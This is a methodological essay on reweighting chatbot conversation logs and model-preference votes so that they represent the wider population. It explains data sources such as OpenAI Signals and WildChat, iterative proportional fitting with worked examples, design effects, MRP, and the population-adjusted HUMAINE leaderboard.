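The first version of OpenAI's Signals leaves out business accounts and, according to its data dictionary, uses a sample of 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI sorts self-reported ages into six bands. It infers gender from first names, using a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are the same gender. OpenAI's October 2026 update runs to September 2026 and still relies on self-reported ages and names.

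The public gets tables rather than individual records, so outsiders can't rake the data. One table breaks topics down by age and another by gender, but none combines age and gender. A researcher can still correct for one variable at a time by turning a table around:

share of a group's messages on a topic = (group's share of the topic × topic's share of all messages) ÷ group's share of all messages

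If writing makes up 25% of all messages, and people aged 18 to 24 send 40% of the writing messages and 50% of all messages, then writing makes up 20% of that group's messages. After doing this for every age band, the researcher can average the bands, weighting each by its share of the population. However, the downloadable age tables are global, so they can't be matched to a national census, and the topic mix within each band still mostly reflects its heaviest users. OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts to protect privacy, which makes the figures for small groups less reliable.

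WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot, contains the full text of each conversation, along with the time, the language, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of the user's IP address. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) used it to study 37,845 Australian conversations and found that most were related to work, defined broadly enough to include academic tasks. WildChat doesn't record age or gender. A researcher could weight the conversations by state, but this would not show whether Australians in general use ChatGPT this way or whether WildChat attracts students and professionals.

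The scrambled addresses are a poor substitute for user accounts. One person may have different addresses at home, at work and on a phone, and an office full of people may share one. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared or had an implausible number of conversations, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4 conversations each. Some of them surely belong to the same people, so weighting every address equally would give some people more weight than others.

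Removing the heaviest users would not make WildChat typical either. Among addresses active on ten days or fewer, 14.5% of conversations were about programming and 21.6% were about creative writing, compared with 5.1% and 3.5% among light users of Bing Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson also found many automated requests in the later data that repeat the same template. They avoided most of these by using only conversations from before September 2024. Automated requests should come out before any weighting because they don't represent a person.

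Donated histories are the best suited to weighting because they link each conversation to a person with known characteristics. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked their 1,252 participants for their age and gender, so they didn't have to guess either from names. But some cells are tiny. Of the 206 participants in Pakistan, only 24% were women and only 16% were over 35. If age and gender are unrelated in this group, it contains about eight women over 35, a shortage like that of older Weibo users in Beijing.

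| Source | What outsiders can analyse | Age and gender | Main obstacle to weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Signals | Tables of message shares | Reported age; gender guessed from names | No individual records |
| WildChat | Full conversations | Neither | Users are hard to identify and unusual |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Complete histories per person | Both, as reported by the user | Small, paid online sample |
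| Bilal and colleagues | Published results from histories per person | Both, plus income and employment | Paid volunteers, very young |

### How far a donated sample is from the population

Bilal and colleagues compared their American participants with census figures for all adults. They argue that active chatbot users would be a better benchmark and that we should therefore expect some deviation from the census. We can check this roughly with Pew's usage rates. In the last column below, we multiply each census share by the group's rate of chatbot use and divide by the overall rate.

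| Group | Donated sample | All adults | Chatbot users (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 58.1% | 51.0% | about 49% |
| Aged 18–34 | 58.2% | 29.0% | about 38% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 52.0% | 30.2% | about 25% |

The better benchmark explains about a third of the age gap. It widens the gender and income gaps, because women use chatbots slightly less than men and people on low incomes use them much less than the well-off. These estimates are rough because Pew's income groups don't match the census brackets exactly, and its users include people who hardly ever open a chatbot, so active users may be younger than the table suggests. Still, most of the skew seems to come from who joined the paid panel, so the unusual makeup of chatbot users is not a good reason to leave the sample unweighted.

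The choice of benchmark also changes the weights. If the target is all adults, participants aged 18 to 34 get an average weight of 0.50 and older participants get 1.70. If the target is chatbot users, those averages are about 0.66 and 1.48.

The Indian sample is more extreme. People aged 18 to 34 make up 89.4% of it but 41.2% of Indian adults, so weighting it to all adults would give each older participant an average weight of about 5.5. Bilal and colleagues couldn't compare incomes because they found no recent figures for the Indian population. Without population figures, a researcher can't weight on income, even if they know every participant's income.

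### Missing ages and wrong guesses

When some users have not given their age, the simplest solution is to drop them, as OpenAI does in its age figures. This is safe only if people who report their age behave like people of the same age who don't. It can also distort the age distribution. Quartz reported that in OpenAI's 2025 study, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from users with a known age. If older users are less willing to give their age, the young adults' share of all messages is lower than that.

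When users' ages are unknown, it is better to estimate how likely each user is to belong to each age group and divide the user among the groups accordingly than to create an "unknown" category, which has no matching census total. Someone with a 70% chance of being under 40 would count as 0.7 of a younger user and 0.3 of an older one. These estimates should not draw on the behaviour under study. If homework questions are used as evidence that a user is young, the results will show that young people ask about homework more than others, whether or not they do.

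Wrong guesses are harder to notice than missing values, because the weighted data can match the margins perfectly even when the guesses are wrong, as with employment in the Swedish study. Suppose a log contains 20 women and 80 men, while the target population is half women. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men ask about health, the correct figure for the population is 40%, but the unweighted log gives 28%.

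Now suppose that a program guesses gender and mislabels 10% of the women and 10% of the men. It labels 26 people as women, but eight of them are men. Only 48% of this mixed group ask about health, compared with 21% of the 74 people it labels as men. Weighting each labelled group to half of the sample gives 34%, so the correction removes only about half of the error, even though the sample appears to have the right gender balance. A researcher who knows the true gender of some users can measure the error rates and adjust for them.

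OpenAI's 95% rule should keep such errors rare when men and women use ChatGPT equally, but it works less well when they don't. Suppose 95 of every 100 people with a given name are women and 5 are men. If men are four times as likely as women to use a chatbot, there will be 20 men for every 95 women among the chatbot's users with that name, so 17% of the chatbot's users with that name will be men. Early ChatGPT use was similarly skewed. About 80% of users had typically masculine names, according to Quartz. The rule also excludes people with ambiguous names, such as Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. It will therefore exclude a larger share of users in countries and language communities where many names are ambiguous.

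### Which variables to weight on

A variable is worth weighting on if it is related both to who ends up in the data and to the behaviour being estimated. In Zou's survey, the share of people who use AI for coding fell by 4.1 percentage points with every ten years of age, while the share who use it for companionship showed no significant trend. If a log's users are younger than the target population, weighting on age will therefore change an estimate of coding but have little effect on an estimate of companionship.

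Reweighting needs to correct for selection into the particular dataset. Gender could matter a great deal for data from Anthropic's linked survey of Claude users, where only 12% of respondents were women, even though chatbot use is similar among American men (50%) and women (47%) overall.

Each additional variable also makes the weights more unequal. When Zou added industry, her effective sample shrank by about a quarter, and her four main estimates moved by an average of only 0.7 points. Adding industry is therefore not worthwhile for estimating which assistant people prefer. It could be worthwhile for estimating how many people use AI to code, because 60% of users in the information industry do so, against 29% of users elsewhere.

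The variable must also mean the same thing in the log and in the population source. OpenAI's age bands run from 25 to 34 and from 35 to 44, while Pew's run from 30 to 49, so the two can't be matched without finer data. Pew's income groups are adjusted for household size and local prices, so a log that records only a user's income bracket can't reproduce them. Definitions of use differ as well. Zou's respondents had used an assistant in the past month, and OpenAI's article counts people active in the past week. Pew asks whether people ever use a chatbot, so it also counts those who try one only twice a year.

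Finally, the figures have to come from the right year. This is easy for age and education, which change slowly in a whole population, so Zou could safely use 2024 census data for a survey in June 2026. Adoption changes much faster. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows the share of adults who use ChatGPT:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
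| 2026 | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

ChatGPT use among people aged 65 and over nearly doubled in a year. In the first survey, Pew asked whether people had ever used ChatGPT; in the second, it asked whether they ever use it, and also asked about other chatbots. The new wording should, if anything, exclude people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up, so it probably doesn't explain the increase.

Zou cites the 2025 release for her adoption rates. In it, Pew Research Center also found that ChatGPT use ranged from 18% of people with no more than a high school education to 52% of those with a postgraduate degree. With the age shares used earlier in this section, the 2025 rates imply that people aged 65 and over make up about 7% of ChatGPT users, and the 2026 rates imply 10%. They were 3.6% of Zou's sample, so their average weight would be 1.9 with the 2025 rates and 2.8 with the 2026 rates, before any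 adjustment for education.

Even up-to-date rates are survey estimates and contain error. Pew's rate for people aged 65 and over has a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so this group could plausibly make up 10% to 12% of chatbot users. This uncertainty carries over into any weights built on the rates, and a researcher can account for it by repeating the calculation with the higher and lower figures.

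## Computing the weights by iterative proportional fitting

Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) takes only a few lines of code to compute the weights once the log has one row per user and the census margins are known. IPF adjusts the weights to match one margin at a time. Matching one margin usually disturbs the match to the previous one, but the mismatch shrinks with every round.

### The algorithm

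1. Give every user i a starting weight wᵢ = 1.
2. Take one variable, such as age. For each category k, compute its current share sₖ, which is the sum of the weights in that category divided by the sum of all weights.
3. Multiply the weight of every user in category k by tₖ ÷ sₖ, where tₖ is the category's share of the target population.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other variables. This completes one round.
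5. Start another round, and stop when every share is close enough to its target.

The starting weights can differ if some records represent more units than others. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) applies the same formula to job vacancies, giving each vacancy a starting weight equal to the number of roles it offers.

Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009), in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data*, report that the procedure usually needs 3 to 10 rounds. They suggest stopping when every share is within, for example, 0.1 percentage points of its target, and setting a limit, such as 75 rounds, in case the shares never get that close. They also advise adjusting the most important variable last, because its shares will match their targets exactly whenever the procedure stops.

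For users of unknown age, Battaglia and colleagues offer a simpler alternative to estimating each person's likely age group. If 4.3% of the sample has no recorded value, they set the target for an "unknown" category at 4.3% and reduce the other targets so that the total stays at 100%. This works for small gaps, but in a log where half of the users give no age, it would leave half of the total weight uncorrected for age.

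### A log of 1,000 users

In a hypothetical country, every adult uses a chatbot, so the census margins for adults are the right target. 40% of adults are under 40, and 40% have a degree. In a log of 1,000 users, 70% are under 40 and 60% have a degree, so both groups are overrepresented.

The first age adjustment multiplies the weights of users under 40 by 400 ÷ 700 = 0.57 and those of older users by 600 ÷ 300 = 2. The weighted number of graduates is then 629, but the target is 400, so the education adjustment multiplies graduates' weights by 0.64 and everyone else's by 1.62. This raises the weighted number of users under 40 from 400 to 422, so the second round starts by adjusting for age again.

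| Cell | Log | Round 1: age | Round 1: education | Round 2: age | Round 2: education | Converged | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 400 | 229 | 145 | 138 | 137 | 137 | 0.34 |
| Under 40, no degree | 300 | 171 | 277 | 262 | 263 | 263 | 0.88 |
| 40 and over, degree | 200 | 400 | 255 | 264 | 263 | 263 | 1.32 |
| 40 and over, no degree | 100 | 200 | 323 | 336 | 337 | 337 | 3.37 |

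After two rounds, the under-40s make up 40.02% of the weighted log, which is within the suggested tolerance. Each user's final weight is the converged figure for their cell divided by the number of users in that cell.

Suppose the shares who use the chatbot for work are 60%, 40%, 50% and 20%, in the order of the table. The unweighted log puts work use at 48%. The weighted figure is

(137 × 60% + 263 × 40% + 263 × 50% + 337 × 20%) ÷ 1,000 = 38.6%

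### What IPF takes from the log

IPF leaves the behaviour within each cell unchanged, so graduates under 40 have a work-use rate of 60% before and after weighting, even if those in the log are keener users than other graduates their age.

IPF also keeps the log's odds ratio, which measures how strongly age and education are related. The log has 400 graduates for every 300 non-graduates among users under 40 (odds of 1.33) and 200 for every 100 among older users (odds of 2). The odds ratio is 1.33 ÷ 2, or two thirds. Each adjustment multiplies a whole row or column by one number, which cancels out of the ratio. The odds ratio in the converged table is therefore still about two thirds, calculated as (137 × 337) ÷ (263 × 263).

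With only four cells, this property gives the answer without any rounds. If x is the number of graduates under 40, the margins fix the other cells at 400 − x, 400 − x and 200 + x, so

x(200 + x) ÷ (400 − x)² = 2/3

and x is 136.9.

The log's odds ratio may not be the population's. Si and Zhou (2019), in *Bayes-raking*, write the IPF solution for a cell in age group a and education group b as

ln(weighted share ÷ log share) = μ + αₐ + βᵦ

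where μ is a constant, αₐ depends only on age and βᵦ only on education. IPF therefore recovers the true table if age and education each multiply a person's chance of being in the log by a fixed factor. A promotion aimed at recent graduates would break this condition, because it would attract young graduates in particular.

If age and education are unrelated in the population, the true cells are 160, 240, 240 and 360 per 1,000 adults. A degree then doubles the chance of being in the log for people under 40 but triples it for older people, so the condition fails. Even so, the correct work-use figure is 38.4%, only 0.2 points below the IPF estimate.

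The error is small because it is the product of two small numbers. The first is the error in the share of graduates under 40, which IPF puts at 13.7% instead of 16%, or 2.3 points too low. The second is the interaction between age and education, which is how much the effect of a degree on work use differs between the age groups. A degree adds 20 points among the under-40s and 30 among older users, so the interaction is −10 points. Multiplying −2.3 points by −10% gives an error of 0.23 points.

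A wrong joint distribution causes a larger error in the estimate when the behaviour is concentrated in one combination of characteristics. Suppose 90% of graduates under 40 use the chatbot for work, against 20% of everyone else, and the population has 220 such graduates per 1,000 adults. Then 35.4% of adults use the chatbot for work, but IPF gives an estimate of 29.6%.

It can also distort comparisons between groups even when the overall figure is nearly right. With the original work-use rates and 220 young graduates per 1,000 adults, the correct overall figure is 37.8%, still close to the IPF estimate. But the true rates of work use are 51% among the under-40s and 29% among older people, while the weighted log gives 47% and 33%, which shrinks the gap from 22 points to 14. For this reason, Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, advise against relying on raking weights for a subgroup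 if a method that uses the joint distribution is available.

A researcher who has only the margins can still calculate how much this could matter. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) proposes reporting the lowest and highest estimates that any joint distribution with the right margins could produce. In the example, there could be anywhere from 0 to 400 graduates under 40, and the estimate is 40% minus a tenth of their share of the population, so it ranges from 36% to 40%. In the version where 90% of young graduates use the chatbot for work, the range is 20% to 48%, which is wide enough that the researcher should look for a census table that combines age and education. These ranges assume the rates within cells are correct.

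### Why these weights and not others

Many sets of weights match the two margins. Weights of 0.40, 0.80, 1.20 and 3.60 would do so as well, and would produce the table in which age and education are unrelated. In *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting*, Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2020) describe the IPF solution as the one with maximum entropy, which means that it spreads the weight as evenly as the targets allow. If pⱼ is the weighted share of cell j and qⱼ is its share of the log, IPF minimises

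Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when weighting changes nothing and grows as the weighted table differs more from the log. It is 0.300 for the IPF weights and 0.305 for the alternative.

In *The iterative proportional fitting algorithm and the NM-method*, Naszodi (2023) shows why minimising it preserves the odds ratio in a table of four cells. With the margins fixed, one cell determines the other three, so the sum depends on a single unknown. Setting its derivative to zero gives

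ln p₁ − ln p₂ − ln p₃ + ln p₄ = ln q₁ − ln q₂ − ln q₃ + ln q₄

and taking the exponential of both sides makes the two odds ratios equal.

Naszodi adds that if the starting table is a random sample of the target population, IPF gives the maximum likelihood estimate, the population table that makes the observed sample most probable. This justification does not apply to a chatbot log, which is not a random sample. Maximum entropy is a sensible rule for choosing among weights that fit equally well, but the weights it selects can still be wrong.

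### How much precision the weights cost

In the example, the 100 older users without a degree are 10% of the log but carry 34% of the weight. If a few of them happen to be unusual, the whole estimate moves. The design effect measures this loss:

design effect = n × Σwᵢ² ÷ (Σwᵢ)²

The squared weights add up to 1,759, so the design effect is 1,000 × 1,759 ÷ 1,000² = 1.759. The effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 1.759, or about 569, so weighting reduces precision about as much as randomly dropping 431 of the 1,000 users would.

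The formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. That isn't true here, because the users with the largest weights are the least likely to use the chatbot for work. Using the effective sample size, the standard error of the 38.6% estimate is √(0.386 × 0.614 ÷ 569), or 2.04 percentage points. A formula that uses each person's actual weight and answer,

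standard error = √(Σwᵢ²(yᵢ − p)²) ÷ Σwᵢ

gives 1.95 points, where yᵢ is 1 for users who use the chatbot for work and 0 for others, and p is the weighted estimate.

Both calculations treat the weights as fixed, although another sample would have produced different weights. Sarig and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as more accurate. The researcher draws 1,000 users from the log at random, allowing repeats, runs IPF on the new sample and computes the estimate. After several hundred repetitions, the spread of the estimates gives the standard error. In the example it should be about 1.8 points. It is lower because IPF restores the correct shares of age and education in every new sample, so chance variation in those shares no longer affects the estimate. The researcher has to draw users rather than conversations because one person's conversations resemble each other.

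Some methods are faster than the bootstrap. For surveys that interview the same people twice and lose some of them in between, *Raking for estimation and inference in panel models with nonignorable attrition* (2025) derives an approximate variance from the IPF steps. All of these methods, including the bootstrap, measure only random error. In the example, that error gives a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 42%.

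### When the procedure does not converge

Contradictory targets are the easiest problem to fix. If the age totals add up to 100 million people and the education totals to 98 million, no set of weights can match both. Converting each set of totals to shares solves this, as long as both sets describe the same population.

Empty cells can prevent IPF from converging, because multiplying zero by any number leaves it at zero. In *Inferring Dynamic Networks from Marginals with Iterative Proportional Fitting*, Chang, Koehler and colleagues (2024) show that IPF converges for a two-way table if at least one table has the right margins and is zero wherever the starting table is zero. Otherwise it can swing back and forth forever.

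Suppose the log had no older users without a degree. Older graduates would have to represent all 600 older people, but the target for graduates of all ages is 400. The age step would keep raising older graduates' total weight to 600, and the education step would keep cutting it to 400 or below.

IPF can also converge on an absurd result. Suppose instead that the cell for under-40s without a degree is empty and the other three cells are as before. The 400 graduates under 40 must now represent everyone under 40, which uses up the whole target for graduates. IPF therefore gradually reduces the weight of the 200 older graduates towards zero and raises the weight of the 100 older non-graduates to 6. Both margins end up correct, but getting within 0.1 points takes about 240 rounds. An unusually slow run is a reason to inspect the cells, not just to raise the limit on rounds.

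Modellers who build artificial populations often replace zeros with a small positive number. Chang and colleagues warn that this can create combinations that do not exist in reality, and offer an algorithm that changes as few cells as possible. In *A Methodology to Match Distributions of Both Household and Person Attributes*, Ye, Konduri and colleagues (2009) fill an empty cell with its share in a larger region, up to a low maximum, because a group missing from the local sample is probably rare there.

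These repairs help complete a population table but don't help weight a log, because raking cannot produce a combination of attributes missing from the sample, as *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) points out.

The usual remedy is to merge the empty cell with a neighbour, but this can hide the problem. If older non-graduates are missing, the researcher could treat everyone aged 40 and over as one group and take the numbers of younger graduates and non-graduates from the census (160 and 240 per 1,000 adults). The weights then converge, but the older group still contains only graduates, 50% of whom use the chatbot for work. The estimate for work use is 49.2%, when the correct figure is 38.4%.

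### Trimming weights or merging categories

Even when no cell is empty, a few users can get very large weights. Trimming lowers every weight above a chosen limit to that limit. Merging categories or dropping a variable prevents some large weights from arising. The table shows how these options affect the 1,000-user example.

| Method | Work use | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
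| No weights | 48.0% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| IPF | 38.6% | 1.76 | 569 |
| IPF, then weights trimmed at 2.5 | 40.4% | 1.50 | 668 |
| IPF with a limit of 2.5 built in | 39.5% | 1.65 | 605 |
| Age only | 44.6% | 1.43 | 700 |

After trimming, the IPF weights no longer match the margins. The share of under-40s rises from 40% to 44%, and so does the share of graduates. Battaglia and colleagues judge trimming by the mean squared error, which is the squared standard error plus the squared bias. Here trimming lowers the standard error from 2.0 to 1.9 points but shifts the estimate by 1.8 points. If the IPF estimate is right, trimming raises the mean squared error from 4.2 to 6.8. Trimming is more useful in small samples, where random error is larger, and for outcomes that differ little between the trimmed group and everyone else.

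Limiting the weights during the fitting can keep the margins intact. Barratt and colleagues treat weighting as an optimisation problem in which the researcher can set a minimum and a maximum weight. In the example, a maximum of 2.5 holds older non-graduates at 250. Older graduates and younger non-graduates rise to 350 each, and the weight of young graduates falls to 0.125. The margins are correct, but young graduates make up only 5% of the weighted log. A maximum below 2 cannot match the margins, because they require at least 200 older non-graduates, even with no young graduates in the table. In that case the researcher can relax the margins a little, for instance by accepting any share of under-40s between 39% and 41%.

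Merging is safe when the merged groups behave alike. Battaglia and colleagues suggest considering a merge for any category that makes up less than about 2% of the sample or of the population. Combining people aged 75 and over with those aged 65 to 74 may add little error, but dropping education from the example adds six points of error because graduates are much more likely to use the chatbot for work. It is sensible to merge small, similar categories first, then limit the weights, and report the estimate with and without that limit.

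### Other ways to weight the same log

In the example, where age and education are unrelated in the population, post-stratification gives the correct 38.4% in one step because it weights each cell to its known size. It is the better choice when the census publishes the joint distribution and every cell contains enough users. But the number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. Six age bands, two genders, four levels of education and 50 states have 62 categories in total but form 2,400 cells, so a log of 1,000 users would leave most of them empty.

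A researcher can combine the two methods by using a joint table of two variables as a single margin in IPF, for example by matching age and education together and the states separately. Battaglia and colleagues recommend this when the two variables are strongly related and the cells are large enough. With the American census table of adults by age and education that Zou used, a researcher does not have to rely on the log's odds ratio for those two variables.

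Population synthesis often has to match totals for households and for people at the same time. Ye and colleagues do this with iterative proportional updating, which gives each household one weight that all its members share. Their small example has eight households with 23 members. Three households of one type must represent 35, so each gets a weight of 11.67, and five of another type must represent 65, so each gets 13. These weights give 111.67 people of the first type instead of 91, so the algorithm multiplies the weight of every household containing such a person by 91 ÷ 111.67 = 0.81. It does the same for the other types of people, then begins another round. The average deviation from the targets fell from 91% to under 10% in the first round, but reducing it to 0.1% took about 250 rounds.

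A chatbot researcher could treat each user as a household and the user's conversations as its members. The weights would then match both the number of users in each age group and, for example, the known number of conversations on phones and on computers. But the two sets of totals have to be compatible. In an example from the documentation of ipfr, an R package for this method, doubling the target number of people while keeping the number of households the same gives large households very high weights and small ones very low weights. In a chatbot log, the heaviest users would dominate in the same way if the target for conversations per user were well above the log's average.

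Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) replaces the raw rate in each cell with a prediction. The researcher fits a model that predicts work use from age, education and other characteristics. The model pulls the estimates for small groups towards those for similar groups, so that three unusual users don't determine the figure for their cell. The final estimate is

Σ πⱼ ŷⱼ

where ŷⱼ is the predicted rate in cell j and πⱼ is the cell's share of the population. HUMAINE, a study of which AI models people prefer, uses a model of this kind.

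MRP can also fill an empty cell, but only by relying on an assumption. If the log has no older non-graduates, a simple model might add 20 points for a degree at every age, as it does among the under-40s, and so predict a rate of 30% for older non-graduates. The overall estimate is then 42.0%, which is much better than the 49.2% from merging but still too high, because the true rate in that cell is 20%.

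MRP needs the size of every cell, which is often unavailable. Researchers can use IPF to build the missing table, starting from a national survey that records all the variables together. Marbach points out that this assumes the variables are related in the same way in every region. He tested his ranges on four Swiss referendums, using census data on age, gender and education, and election results for the parties' vote shares in each of the 26 cantons. The ranges were narrow compared with the differences between cantons, partly because the model contained no interactions between party and the census variables. Adding them widened the ranges substantially.

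Si and Zhou build the margins into the model, so that uncertainty about the cell sizes carries over into the final estimate. In their simulations, this method did as well as ordinary raking in large samples and better when many cells were sparse or empty.

| Method | Population data needed | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | Size of every cell | A few well-filled cells | Huge weights in tiny cells |
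| IPF | Margins | Several variables with no joint table | Wrong joint distribution |
| Iterative proportional updating | Totals at two levels | Records grouped by household or user | Extreme weights if the totals conflict |
| MRP | Size of every cell, known or estimated | One important outcome and many sparse cells | Wrong model |

IPF is a reasonable starting point for most logs. It needs only published margins, and the same weights can be used for every question about the log, whereas MRP needs a new model for each outcome. MRP is worth the effort when the researcher wants figures for small groups, or when bounds like Marbach's are narrow but the cells contain few observations.

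Free software exists for all of these methods. In R, anesrake performs raking with optional trimming, ipfr handles both IPF and iterative proportional updating, and the survey package computes standard errors that account for the weights. Marbach's mrpbounds calculates the range of estimates consistent with the margins. In Python, Meta's balance performs post-stratification and raking and reports the design effect, while Barratt and colleagues' rsw handles limits on weights and approximate margins. Stan, which Si and Zhou used, can fit the models for MRP. If no cell is empty and the weights have no limits, every correct IPF program converges to the same answer, so running two of them is an easy way to catch a coding error.

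## Weighting preference votes

IPF weights work for votes as well as for conversations, but votes need an extra step. Each vote compares only two AI models, and different models face different opponents. A model that mostly faces weak opponents will win more often than an equally good one that faces strong opponents. Researchers therefore estimate a score for every model from all the votes together.

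### From votes to scores

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each AI model i a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. Only the differences between scores matter, so the researcher fixes one model's score and measures the others against it.

The best-fitting scores are those that make the observed votes most probable. If vote n has weight wₙ, they maximise the weighted log-likelihood

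Σ wₙ [yₙ ln pₙ + (1 − yₙ) ln(1 − pₙ)]

where yₙ is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and pₙ is the chance of a win that the scores imply. As with conversations, the researcher divides each person's weight among their votes.

Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B among people under 40 and 40% among older people. If 70% of voters but only 40% of the population are under 40, younger voters get a weight of 0.57 and older voters get a weight of 2.

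| | Share under 40 | A's win rate | θ of A minus θ of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted votes | 70% | 54% | +0.16 |
| Weighted to the population | 40% | 48% | −0.08 |

The ranking reverses even though nobody has changed their mind. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses a common scale on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. On that scale, A goes from 28 points ahead to 14 points behind.

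The same paper also weights votes so that popular match-ups don't dominate, dividing each vote by the share of all votes that compared the same two models. A researcher can multiply these weights by demographic ones.

With three or more models, a pooled score can be misleading when people disagree, even if the weights are perfect. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit to people with different tastes ranks the options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. For example, if 60% of people rank three models A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so B averages 70% and ranks first, even though most people prefer A to B.

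### HUMAINE

The closest precedent for a population-adjusted ranking is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow built from the votes of 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). All three work at Prolific, which recruited and paid the participants. Prolific sells access to such participants, so it has an interest in showing that recruited samples are better than Chatbot Arena's volunteers.

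Participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked a winner or declared a tie, first on four specific qualities, such as communication style, and then overall. The study compared 28 models and collected 119,890 judgments.

Prolific recruited people in 22 demographic strata. The US and UK each had three age bands and four ethnic groups, with three political groups in the US and five in the UK. The strata overlap, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 belongs to three of them. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Within each one, an algorithm chose the pairs of models whose results were hardest to predict, because votes on those pairs are the most informative.

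Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 according to the statistical model. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate.

| Characteristic | Average difference between a model's rank in a group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Gemini did better with older people than with younger ones. A leaderboard whose voters are mostly young would therefore rank Magistral higher than one with a representative sample of voters. Older participants declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% for the youngest group.

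Some of these rank shifts are probably noise, since a small change in score can move a model several places when scores are close.

### How HUMAINE adjusts to the population

HUMAINE extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and group differences. When a participant compares models i and j, the advantage of i is

η = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ) ÷ √3

Here uᵢ is the sum of three adjustments to model i's score, one each for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the proportions e^η : ν : e^−η, where a larger ν means more ties. The model is hierarchical, so it pulls uncertain group estimates towards the overall score, as MRP does.

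To adjust model i's score to the population, Petrova and colleagues average its adjustments using each group's population share:

adjusted θᵢ = θᵢ + (Σ wₐ uᵢₐ + Σ wₑ uᵢₑ + Σ wₚ uᵢₚ) ÷ √3

The three sums run over age, ethnic and political groups, and each w is a group's share of the population. The paper describes these shares as census data, but neither country's census records party support, so the political shares must come from another source.

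The formula needs only margins because it adds the effects together. Suppose that, leaving out the √3, a model gains 0.3 points among young people and 0.2 among Democrats. If 30% of the population is young and 40% is Democratic, the average gain is 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, regardless of how many young people are Democrats. If young Democrats liked the model by a further 0.3, the average would also depend on their share of the population. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, which would add between 0 and 0.09 to the average.

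HUMAINE assumes that there are no such interactions. Petrova and colleagues checked this by looking at how often different combinations of groups declared ties. Interactions explained from 7% of the variation in tie rates (age and politics in the US) to 50% (politics and ethnicity in the UK). The highest figure is unreliable because some British groups were tiny, with only 26 observations for Black supporters of Reform UK. More importantly, tie rates measure how decisive people are, not which language model they prefer. Young Democrats could declare ties as often as the additive model predicts but differ from its predictions about which language model they favour, so the check is weak evidence that the adjusted ranking is right.

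HUMAINE also averages scores, whereas a weighted Bradley–Terry fit averages votes. In the example with models A and B, both approaches put A's win rate at 48%. They can differ when a minority strongly prefers one model. Suppose model A wins 99% of votes from a fifth of the population and 35% from everyone else. A then wins 48% of all votes, but averaging the scores implies a 60% win rate and ranks A first.

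The adjustment does not cover gender, education or socioeconomic status, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out familiarity with AI, which is a concern with Prolific participants here, as it was in Zou's survey. An earlier dataset, PRISM, did record familiarity. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), its 1,500 participants in 75 countries were also recruited through Prolific. Before rating any answers, they reported how familiar they were with AI models and how they used them.

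Petrova and colleagues don't show the ranking without the population adjustment, so readers can't tell how much the adjustment changed it. They also didn't test the adjusted ranking against an independent survey. HUMAINE shows that preferences differ by age, but it doesn't show that American and British adults would produce its overall ranking.

### Prompts and repeat voters

Voters on an open site write their own prompts and pick the winner. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's score as an average over the prompts people submit, so a different mix of prompts can change the ranking even if the voters stay the same.

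Suppose young and old users both prefer model A on 55% of everyday questions but only 40% of trick questions. If 60% of the prompts on a comparison site are trick questions, A wins 46% of the votes. If trick questions make up only 10% of ordinary chatbot use, A would win 53.5% of votes on those prompts. Weighting by age can't correct the difference because both age groups vote the same way. The researcher would have to weight the prompts to match the mix of question types in ordinary use.

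*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) sorts prompts from Arena into 30 groups by meaning and fits separate Bradley–Terry scores for each group. It then changes the groups' shares to create difficult test cases for ranking methods. A researcher could instead set the shares to match real usage, although some groups would have few votes. The study required only five comparisons per group for each model it included.

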